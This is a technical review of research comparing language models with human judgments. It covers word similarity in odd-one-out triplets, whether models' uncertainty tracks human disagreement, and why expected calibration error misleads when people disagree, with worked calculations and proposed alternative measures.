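There are reasons to expect either kind of closeness from a model trained to predict text. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* argues that such a model has to learn associations, because words that occur together help to predict each other. For example, "meow" is a good guess after "the cat let out a". But "cat" and "rat" fit into many of the same sentences, so a model can treat them alike when it predicts what follows. Which effect dominates in the vectors has to be measured.

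The most direct evidence for type comes from Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*. They compared distances between word vectors from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with response times from 768 students, who saw one word and then decided as quickly as possible whether a second string of letters was a real word. People do this faster when the first word is related to the second.

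In the model, opposites were on average at the 68th percentile of closeness, members of the same category at the 63rd, and synonyms at the 62nd. Words that form a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top", were at about the 30th. The kind of relation made much less difference to people's judgments.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, response times are very noisy, and noise moves the average of every group towards the middle, so people's results would look flat even if their memory were organised like the model's. Digutsch and Kosinski acknowledge that the different methods of measurement could explain the result. Second, the vectors came from a version of GPT-3 intended for measuring similarity, so they may differ from those of an ordinary language model.

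The third weakness is in the categories. "Script" pairs, which belong to the same familiar situation, are associations, and they were also at the 68th percentile. So the model's vectors seem to put little weight on whether words merely form a phrase, but a lot on whether things go together in life.

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared kind with size instead of association. It used 46 round objects: 21 fruits and vegetables and 25 human-made objects. An orange could be closer to a pumpkin in kind but closer to a ball in size. People answered anchored questions about either kind or size. Three tuned models got these questions and a neutral one that mentioned neither.

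| Model | Neutral answers and human "kind" map | Neutral answers and human "size" map |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The correlations show that these models judge similarity by kind unless told otherwise. When told to judge by size, they still matched the human size map only moderately, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.63. But people never answered the neutral question, so they may well judge by kind too.

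*Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared static embeddings with three prompted models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. The prompted models were better at producing the word that people most often name in response to a given word. On the three sets of triplets that De Deyne used, GPT-4.1 did about as well as the static embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 did worse than the best static embeddings. Song and colleagues conclude that prompted models are better at similarity and static embeddings at relatedness.

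That would fit the idea that newer models lean towards type, but the triplets' labels are doubtful. Song and colleagues count all the triplets as tests of relatedness, including "banana", "cherry" and "pineapple", whereas De Deyne found that similarity explained more of people's choices on the concrete ones. Song and colleagues also note that they took choices from vectors for one group of models and from written answers for the other, which could itself produce such a difference.

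### Does a model have one structure of concepts?

If a model's idea of similarity changes with the task, a result from triplets may not apply elsewhere. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* tested this with its 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. It used three tasks to map how people organise these concepts:

- Belgian students listed features of each concept in Dutch, and four raters then judged which features applied to which concepts.
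- Eighteen American online workers answered 3,600 anchored triplet questions.
- Ten other online workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

Each task gave a three-dimensional map of the 30 concepts. The feature map accounted for 96% of the variation in the triplet map and 84% in the rating map, and the triplet and rating maps shared 72%. People's answers therefore gave much the same structure despite differences in task, language and country.

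GPT-3 did the same three tasks. The next table shows how much of the variation in each human map its own maps explained.

| GPT-3's map from | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variation, no more than the least similar pair of human maps. Its rating map shared less than half of its variation with either. Google's FLAN models, which did only the triplet and rating tasks, were also less consistent than people, and one model's ratings did not separate tools from animals. Asking models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to people's, but made only some models more consistent.

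The study shows that these models gave inconsistent answers, but they may still have had a stable structure of concepts. A model that is bad at using a seven-point scale would produce a poor rating map whatever its concepts were like. GPT-3's feature judgements also look unreliable. It listed wings as a feature of anvils, and when it checked every concept–feature pair, the share counted as true rose from 5% to 45% (own calculation).

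People could also achieve high consistency fairly easily, because the gap between tools and animals made up most of the structure in their maps. None of the 30 concepts was chosen for its association with another, so the study compares tasks rather than the two kinds of closeness.

Later results look more favourable. In De Deyne's study, GPT-4's ratings for the random words correlated with human choices at 0.85 when it saw pairs and 0.84 when it saw triplets. But it rated each pair in both cases, so the two tasks were more alike than listing features and choosing a word. The two sets of ratings could in theory correlate with each other at only 0.43 (own calculation), although the true figure is probably much higher.

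### What one accuracy figure can hide

When raters judge similarity in different ways, the majority choice on a triplet partly reflects which way is more common. Suppose type and association give different answers on 20% of triplets, and 60% of raters go by association on all of these. One model always goes by type and another always goes by association, and both match the majority on 85% of the other triplets. The type model then matches the majority on 68% of all triplets, and the association model on 88%.

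Scored against the majority answer, the first model gets 68% and the second 88%, although they are equally accurate about what the words mean (own calculation). If only 45% of raters went by association, the majority answer on the disputed triplets would change and the two scores would swap. Scoring against individual raters' answers would reduce the original gap from 20 points to 4, because the first model agrees with 40% of raters on the disputed triplets.

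Two models can also get equal scores for different reasons. One might know the words well but judge similarity in the way fewer people do, while the other judges it as most people do but makes more mistakes of other kinds. Reporting accuracy separately for triplets where type and association pick different odd words would distinguish the two models.

A clearer question would help too. Raters and prompted models could answer each triplet twice, once about which target is the same kind of thing as the anchor and once about which goes with it. The distances between word vectors computed from single words would be the same for both questions, so comparing them with each set of human answers would show which kind of closeness they reflect.

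The existing 3TT votes could show whether raters differ in this way. Each person judged about 50 triplets, of which about ten would be disputed if the hypothetical 20% share were right. Ten disputed triplets are too few to classify one rater reliably, but 1,322 raters should be enough to test whether those who go by association on one triplet tend to do so on others.

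## Does a model's certainty follow human disagreement?

A language model's margin of preference is only weakly related to how much people agree, even in models that pick the majority choice as often as people do. Studies of other tasks mostly find the same. The weak link on triplets may not be a separate failing, because the models' rate of wrong choices would already lead us to expect a similarly weak link. The usual test of a model's certainty is misleading where people disagree, so triplets need a different test.

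### Gamma in the 32 models

Linhardt and colleagues found that γ, the correlation between a model's margin and human agreement, was below 0.4 in every case. Noise in the votes would limit even a perfect model to about 0.84, so noise explains only a small part of the shortfall from 1. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Yet γ correlates strongly with choice accuracy, at 0.93 for pretrained models and 0.95 for tuned ones. γ can be low and still track accuracy this closely because it is calculated across triplets within one layer of one model, while these correlations are calculated across layers and models. If γ is near 0 in layers with low accuracy and near 0.35 in layers with high accuracy, the points can lie close to a straight line even though no γ is high.

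A simple model shows why the two scores rise together. Suppose a layer's similarity difference is proportional to the human vote difference, plus random noise whose typical size is the same for every triplet. With less noise, the layer makes more correct choices and its margins follow human agreement more closely. The table assumes a spread of votes like that in 3TT and takes the size of the similarity difference as the margin (own calculation).

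| Choice accuracy | Correlation between margin and agreement |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.11 |
| 82% | 0.29 |

The two columns correlate at 0.99, although no value in the second exceeds 0.3. The correlation is this low at 82% accuracy because the noise needed to reduce accuracy that far is about as large as the average vote difference. A choice depends only on which target is ahead, which the noise often leaves unchanged, but it distorts the size of the lead much more.

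So a γ somewhat below 0.4 is about what we should expect from a model that is right 82% of the time. Linhardt and colleagues correctly conclude that the distance ratio models human disagreement poorly, but the low γ may not be a separate problem from the wrong choices, because whatever makes a model choose wrongly may also add noise to its margins. The calculation depends on the noise being equally large everywhere, and a model that erred mainly on triplets that people disagree on would have a higher γ at the same accuracy. Comparing each model's γ with the value predicted from its accuracy would be more informative than comparing it with 1.

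The layers that fall short by this comparison are mainly the residual-stream layers of the pretrained Qwen and Minitron models. If abnormal first-token vectors are the cause, they could affect margins more than choices. When the anchor is one token long and both targets are longer, both distances are close to 2, the maximum. A model with distances of 1.96 and 1.98 can still choose correctly, but its margin is only 0.01, however strongly people agree.

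### Uncertainty in question answering

The closest comparison comes from a study of questions instead of triplets. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 15 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a tuned version. They used three collections of multiple-choice questions for which the spread of human answers is known:

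- ProtoQA has 8,724 survey questions without a correct answer, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach. Each has about 89 respondents.
- CamChoice has 504 reading comprehension questions with four options.
- A set named after the psychologist Jennifer Coane has 421 general knowledge questions, which older adults answered. It also gives their response times.

The researchers measured disagreement among people by entropy. For answer shares p₁, p₂ and so on,

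H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty in many ways, all based on the probabilities it assigns to the next token. These measures included the entropy over the answer letters and 1 minus the probability of the most likely token. The researchers correlated each measure with the entropy of people's answers across questions.

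The correlations were mostly positive but weak to moderate. They were clearest on the general knowledge questions, appeared only for some models and measures on CamChoice, and were consistent but very weak on ProtoQA. When models answered the general knowledge questions without answer options, almost no measure correlated with how long people took to answer. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their uncertainty was no more like people's. Tuning made models' uncertainty less like people's on nearly every measure for the general knowledge questions.

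The models' internal activations predicted human disagreement better than their output probabilities did. Moore and colleagues trained a linear regression for each layer to predict human entropy from the activations at the last token of each question, and tested it on questions left out of the training. In Gemma 2 9B, the best layer reached a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

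The difference is real, but the two numbers measure different things. The regression used human data to find which directions in the activations go with disagreement, whereas the output probabilities were not fitted to human data. The regression could also work by detecting topics that older adults tend to know little about. Human entropy would then be predictable from a question's content even if the model were not uncertain. Training the same regression on simple word vectors of the questions would show how much of the 0.6 comes from topic alone.

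### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies found links of similar strength, with γ below 0.4 in one and a best output correlation of 0.32 in the other. Neither found an effect of model size. The comparison can't be exact, because one study used Pearson's correlation and distances between single words, and the other used Spearman's and answer probabilities.

People also disagree for different reasons on different tasks. On a general knowledge question, they mostly disagree because some don't know the answer, and facts that few people know probably also appear less often in text. Models and people can therefore be unsure about the same questions because both have rarely seen the answer. On a triplet, people usually know all three words and differ over which link matters. ProtoQA resembles triplets most in this respect, because its questions have no correct answer, and the correlations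 on it were very weak.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with another kind of question. Five people judged whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither, and then judged the same statement against a photograph of the scene. Thirteen models that accept text and images did both tasks. The models' entropy correlated only weakly with two measures of human uncertainty, the entropy of the labels and people's lack of confidence, at a median of 0.235 for descriptions and 0.147 for photographs. Part of this weakness must come from noise in the human data, because five judgements are few.

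The study also shows that people can disagree as a group while each is fairly sure of their own answer. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's average confidence in their judgements of the descriptions was 5.39 when all five agreed and still 4.67 when they split three to two. A 13–12 vote in 3TT could likewise come from 25 people who are each fairly sure. A model that tracks how hesitant one person would be may therefore predict votes badly. Consistent with this, Moore and colleagues found that their regressions predicted the spread of a group's answers better than they predicted average response times, which the researchers treat as a measure of individual uncertainty.

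### Does tuning weaken the link?

The results on tuning seem to differ. Moore and colleagues found that tuning makes a model's uncertainty less human-like, while Linhardt and colleagues describe the γ results for pretrained and tuned models as mostly comparable, apart from the Qwen and Minitron layers. Both could be right if tuning changes a model's output probabilities more than its word vectors.

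*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger tuned models often put a probability near 1 on their answer. If nearly all the values are close to 1, little variation is left to correlate with human disagreement. The study compared these probabilities with the confidence that models state in words, not with human votes, so it suggests a possible mechanism but doesn't test it directly.

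Earlier results for sentences show a similar but weaker pattern. When Kauf and colleagues scored models by the probability of whole sentences, tuning lowered accuracy from 82% to 73% for Mistral and from 79% to 74% for Falcon, while MPT stayed at 71%.

Not every study finds this effect. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) compared the variety in models' creative writing with that in people's, and found no significant difference between pretrained models (0.274 on its calibration score) and tuned ones (0.305). The kind of training may matter more than whether a model has been tuned. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 set-ups on three tasks. Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made models worse at predicting disagreement, while plain step-by-step prompting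 helped models tuned on human feedback. Training that rewards a single checkable answer could plausibly teach a model to ignore the other answers people give.

Researchers could use 3TT to answer this question for triplets by computing γ twice for the pretrained and tuned versions of each model, once from word vectors and once from the probabilities of the two targets. If tuning mainly affects the outputs, only the γ computed from probabilities should fall.

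### Vision models and uncertain triplets

Researchers first asked this question about vision models. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the THINGS photograph triplets into 11 groups by human uncertainty. Most triplets have an answer from only one person, so the team estimated the uncertainty with VICE, a model fitted to human odd-one-out choices. Every vision model they tested made more errors as human uncertainty rose.

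Much of this increase is unavoidable. The researchers scored models against individual answers, and when people split evenly among three objects, any choice will disagree with two-thirds of their answers. Triplets on which people are nearly certain are more informative, because a good model should make almost no errors there. Vision models trained only on the ImageNet collection missed 10% to 30% of these triplets. Models trained on images with captions, and one very large image classifier, missed almost none.

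To compare uncertainty directly, Muttenthaler and colleagues also turned each model's three similarities into probabilities, computed the entropy for every triplet, and correlated it with the entropy from VICE. No model had a strong positive correlation. Caption-trained models made almost no errors on clear triplets, so a model can evidently be right where people agree and still predict poorly how much they agree elsewhere.

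### Expected calibration error

Correlations such as γ ignore whether a model's certainty has the right size. The usual test of that is calibration. A model is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, on 60% of those it answers with 60% confidence, and so on. Researchers measure the departure from this with expected calibration error (ECE):

1. Record the probability the model gives to its preferred answer on each question. This is its confidence.
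2. Sort the questions into bins by confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.9.
3. In each bin, take the difference between the share of correct answers and the average confidence.
4. Average the sizes of these differences, weighted by the number of questions in each bin.

As a formula, with N questions and |Bₘ| of them in bin m,

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

The procedure needs a correct answer for each question, and researchers often use the human majority choice. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this fails when people are divided. If a model's probabilities exactly match the share of people who gave each answer, its top answer is always the majority choice, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is only as high as the majority share, and ECE counts the gap between the two as an error.

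The average majority share in 3TT is 0.82, so a model whose probabilities matched the vote shares exactly would have an ECE of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 (own calculation). To reduce this to 0, the model would have to assign a probability of 1 to the majority choice even when the vote was 13–12.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human votes each on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The set contains only pairs on which an earlier group of five people had disagreed. The exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an older language model trained on this task, had an ECE of 0.14, so by this standard measure the model looked better calibrated than the human votes themselves.

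The objection applies to scoring against the majority. If the correct answer is instead the answer of one randomly chosen person, a model whose probabilities equal the shares of people choosing each word has accuracy that matches its confidence, and its ECE is 0 apart from sampling noise. Muttenthaler and colleagues used ECE in this form, with individual human answers. Even in this form, ECE checks only averages. A model that gave 82% to the majority choice on every 3TT triplet would also have an ECE near 0, though its confidence would not show which triplets divide people.

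The binning also affects comparisons with people. Moore and colleagues report that on the general knowledge questions every model had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty, while human errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. But they computed the human figure question by question, which by itself makes people look worse, because errors can't cancel out as they can within a bin.

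### Three measures that use all the votes

Baan and colleagues propose three replacements, all of which compare a model's probabilities with the human shares on each question:

- The entropy error is the model's entropy minus the human entropy. It is positive if the model is less decided than people and negative if it is more decided.
- The ranking score is the share of questions on which the model puts all the answers in the same order as people do.
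- The distribution error is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

With two targets, the last two become very simple. Putting two targets in the right order is the same as picking the majority choice, so the ranking score equals choice accuracy. The total variation distance is just the difference between the model's probability for one target and the share of people who chose it:

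distance = |p − q|

For "abacus", 22 of 24 people chose "calculator" over "chopstick". The table compares two invented answers, with entropy in bits (own calculation).

| Model's answer | Entropy error | Ranking | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for "calculator" | 0.47 | right | 0.22 |
| 92% for "chopstick" | 0 | wrong | 0.83 |

Like γ, the entropy error does not depend on which target is favoured. The second answer gets a perfect entropy error because it is as concentrated as people's choices are, but the distance penalises it heavily because it favours the word that almost nobody chose.

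Distance also reverses some of the rankings from ECE. The next table gives both measures for four invented models on 3TT, with ECE scored against the majority choice (own calculation).

| Model | Choice accuracy | ECE | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the exact vote shares | 100% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Certain of the majority choice every time | 100% | 0 | 0.18 |
| Always 82% sure, right on 82% of triplets | 82% | 0 | 0.21 |
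| Always gives each target 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.32 |

Three of these models have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) but contain no information about where people disagree, and the only model that does contain this information has the worst ECE.

*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) also favours comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of human labels, and points out that classifiers trained on consensus labels learn to put most of their probability on one answer. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) adapts calibration error to labels that are themselves probabilities.

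### From similarities to vote shares

Word vectors give similarities, which must be converted to probabilities before the distance can be applied to triplets. The logistic rule given earlier does this by turning the similarity difference d into a predicted share p for the first target. A higher temperature T brings p closer to 50%. The next table combines real votes from Borghesani and colleagues with invented similarity differences, and its last three columns give p at three temperatures (own calculation).

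| Anchor: targets | Votes | Human share | d | T = 0.05 | T = 0.15 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abacus: calculator / chopstick | 22–2 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| jean: denim / pant | 21–15 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| trolley: carousel / grocery | 22–7 | 0.76 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| coffeemaker: kitchenette / thermos | 13–12 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
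| Average distance | | | | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

At T = 0.05 the model is far too certain, and at T = 0.5 it is too uncertain about "calculator". A temperature of 0.15 gives nearly the best fit. No temperature can make the model give "carousel" the higher probability, so that mistake adds to the distance in every column. The order in which the file lists the two targets doesn't matter, because swapping them turns p into 1 − p and q into 1 − q, which leaves the distance unchanged.

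A researcher would fit T on some of the triplets and compute the distance on the others, as with the choice of layer. A single temperature leaves little room for overfitting, and a more flexible correction may not need many more parameters. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people find cases of cyberbullying, a correction with 12 parameters brought the average distance to 0.233. Training the model on the human label shares lowered it only to 0.228.

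The temperature should be fitted to the vote shares rather than the majority choices. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures both ways for image classifiers and older language models, and compared the results with human label shares. The temperature fitted to shares was always higher, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentence pairs. Using the temperature fitted to majority choices instead raised the Brier score, the average squared difference from the human shares, by up to 0.134.

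Part of that gap may come from the data used to fit the two temperatures. Dogah fitted the majority-based temperature on a separate validation set and the share-based one on half of the test set. For language, the test set was ChaosNLI, whose sentence pairs were chosen to be divisive. The best-fitting temperature is higher on harder questions with either kind of label. In 3TT, both temperatures could be fitted on the same triplets, which would isolate the effect of the labels.

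Choosing the temperature by ECE is no better. When Baan and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, the average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which would suggest a near-perfect correction. The new temperature removed some of the worst errors but worsened predictions that had matched people almost exactly. On average, the model went from being more certain than people to being less certain.

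A researcher could also get shares from written answers, by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the model names each target. These answers tend to vary too little. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models' answers almost never varied as much as people's, and raising the sampling temperature often produced endless random tokens before the answers became as varied as people's. Telling the models to answer as different kinds of people helped little. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which also sampled 100 answers per question, a model before fine-tuning gave no answer that matched any human one on about 30% of the questions. This mismatch should be a smaller problem for triplets, which have only two valid answers, but a model that names the same target 100 times would still predict a unanimous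 vote.

### How small a distance is good?

The average distance between models' labels and people's is hard to interpret without a figure for how far people are from each other. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a group of language models labelled kinds of solidarity in speeches. The group's labels had an average total variation distance of 0.49 from people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the human labellers were split into two groups ten times, the two groups were almost as far apart, at 0.45 on average. Randomised labels had a distance of 0.75.

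Baan and colleagues built their benchmark from ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes on each question. They drew 20 of those votes, treated the shares in that sample as a model's prediction, and measured the distance between that prediction and the shares in all 100. They did this twice, and the two samples' distances were distributed almost identically across questions. RoBERTa's distances were distributed very differently, with many more large errors, and adjusting its temperature hardly helped. The benchmark slightly overstates how well people do, because the 20 votes are also among the 100 used as the standard.

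3TT has only about 25 votes per triplet, so it makes more sense to split each triplet's votes randomly into halves, as for split-half reliability, and average the distance between the halves over all triplets and many splits. The model's distance from one of the halves can then be compared with this human figure.

With the votes in 3TT, the two halves should be about 0.11 apart (own calculation). As with split-half reliability, a model can do better than this. A model that gave the true population shares would be about 0.08 from a half of the votes and 0.05 from all of them (own calculation). A result near 0.05 on the full votes would therefore be about as good as these data can measure, while the model whose certainty is always 82% would be at about 0.21.

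These floors depend heavily on the number of votes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) warns that such comparisons need many labels per question, which most existing collections lack. Riedler and colleagues also measured total variation distance, and their best model was 0.185 from people on written descriptions and 0.388 on photographs. With five people per question, even a model that gave the true shares would score well above 0, so 0.185 may be better than it looks. The gap between the two figures is harder to attribute to noise, because the same people judged both versions and disagreed about equally often.
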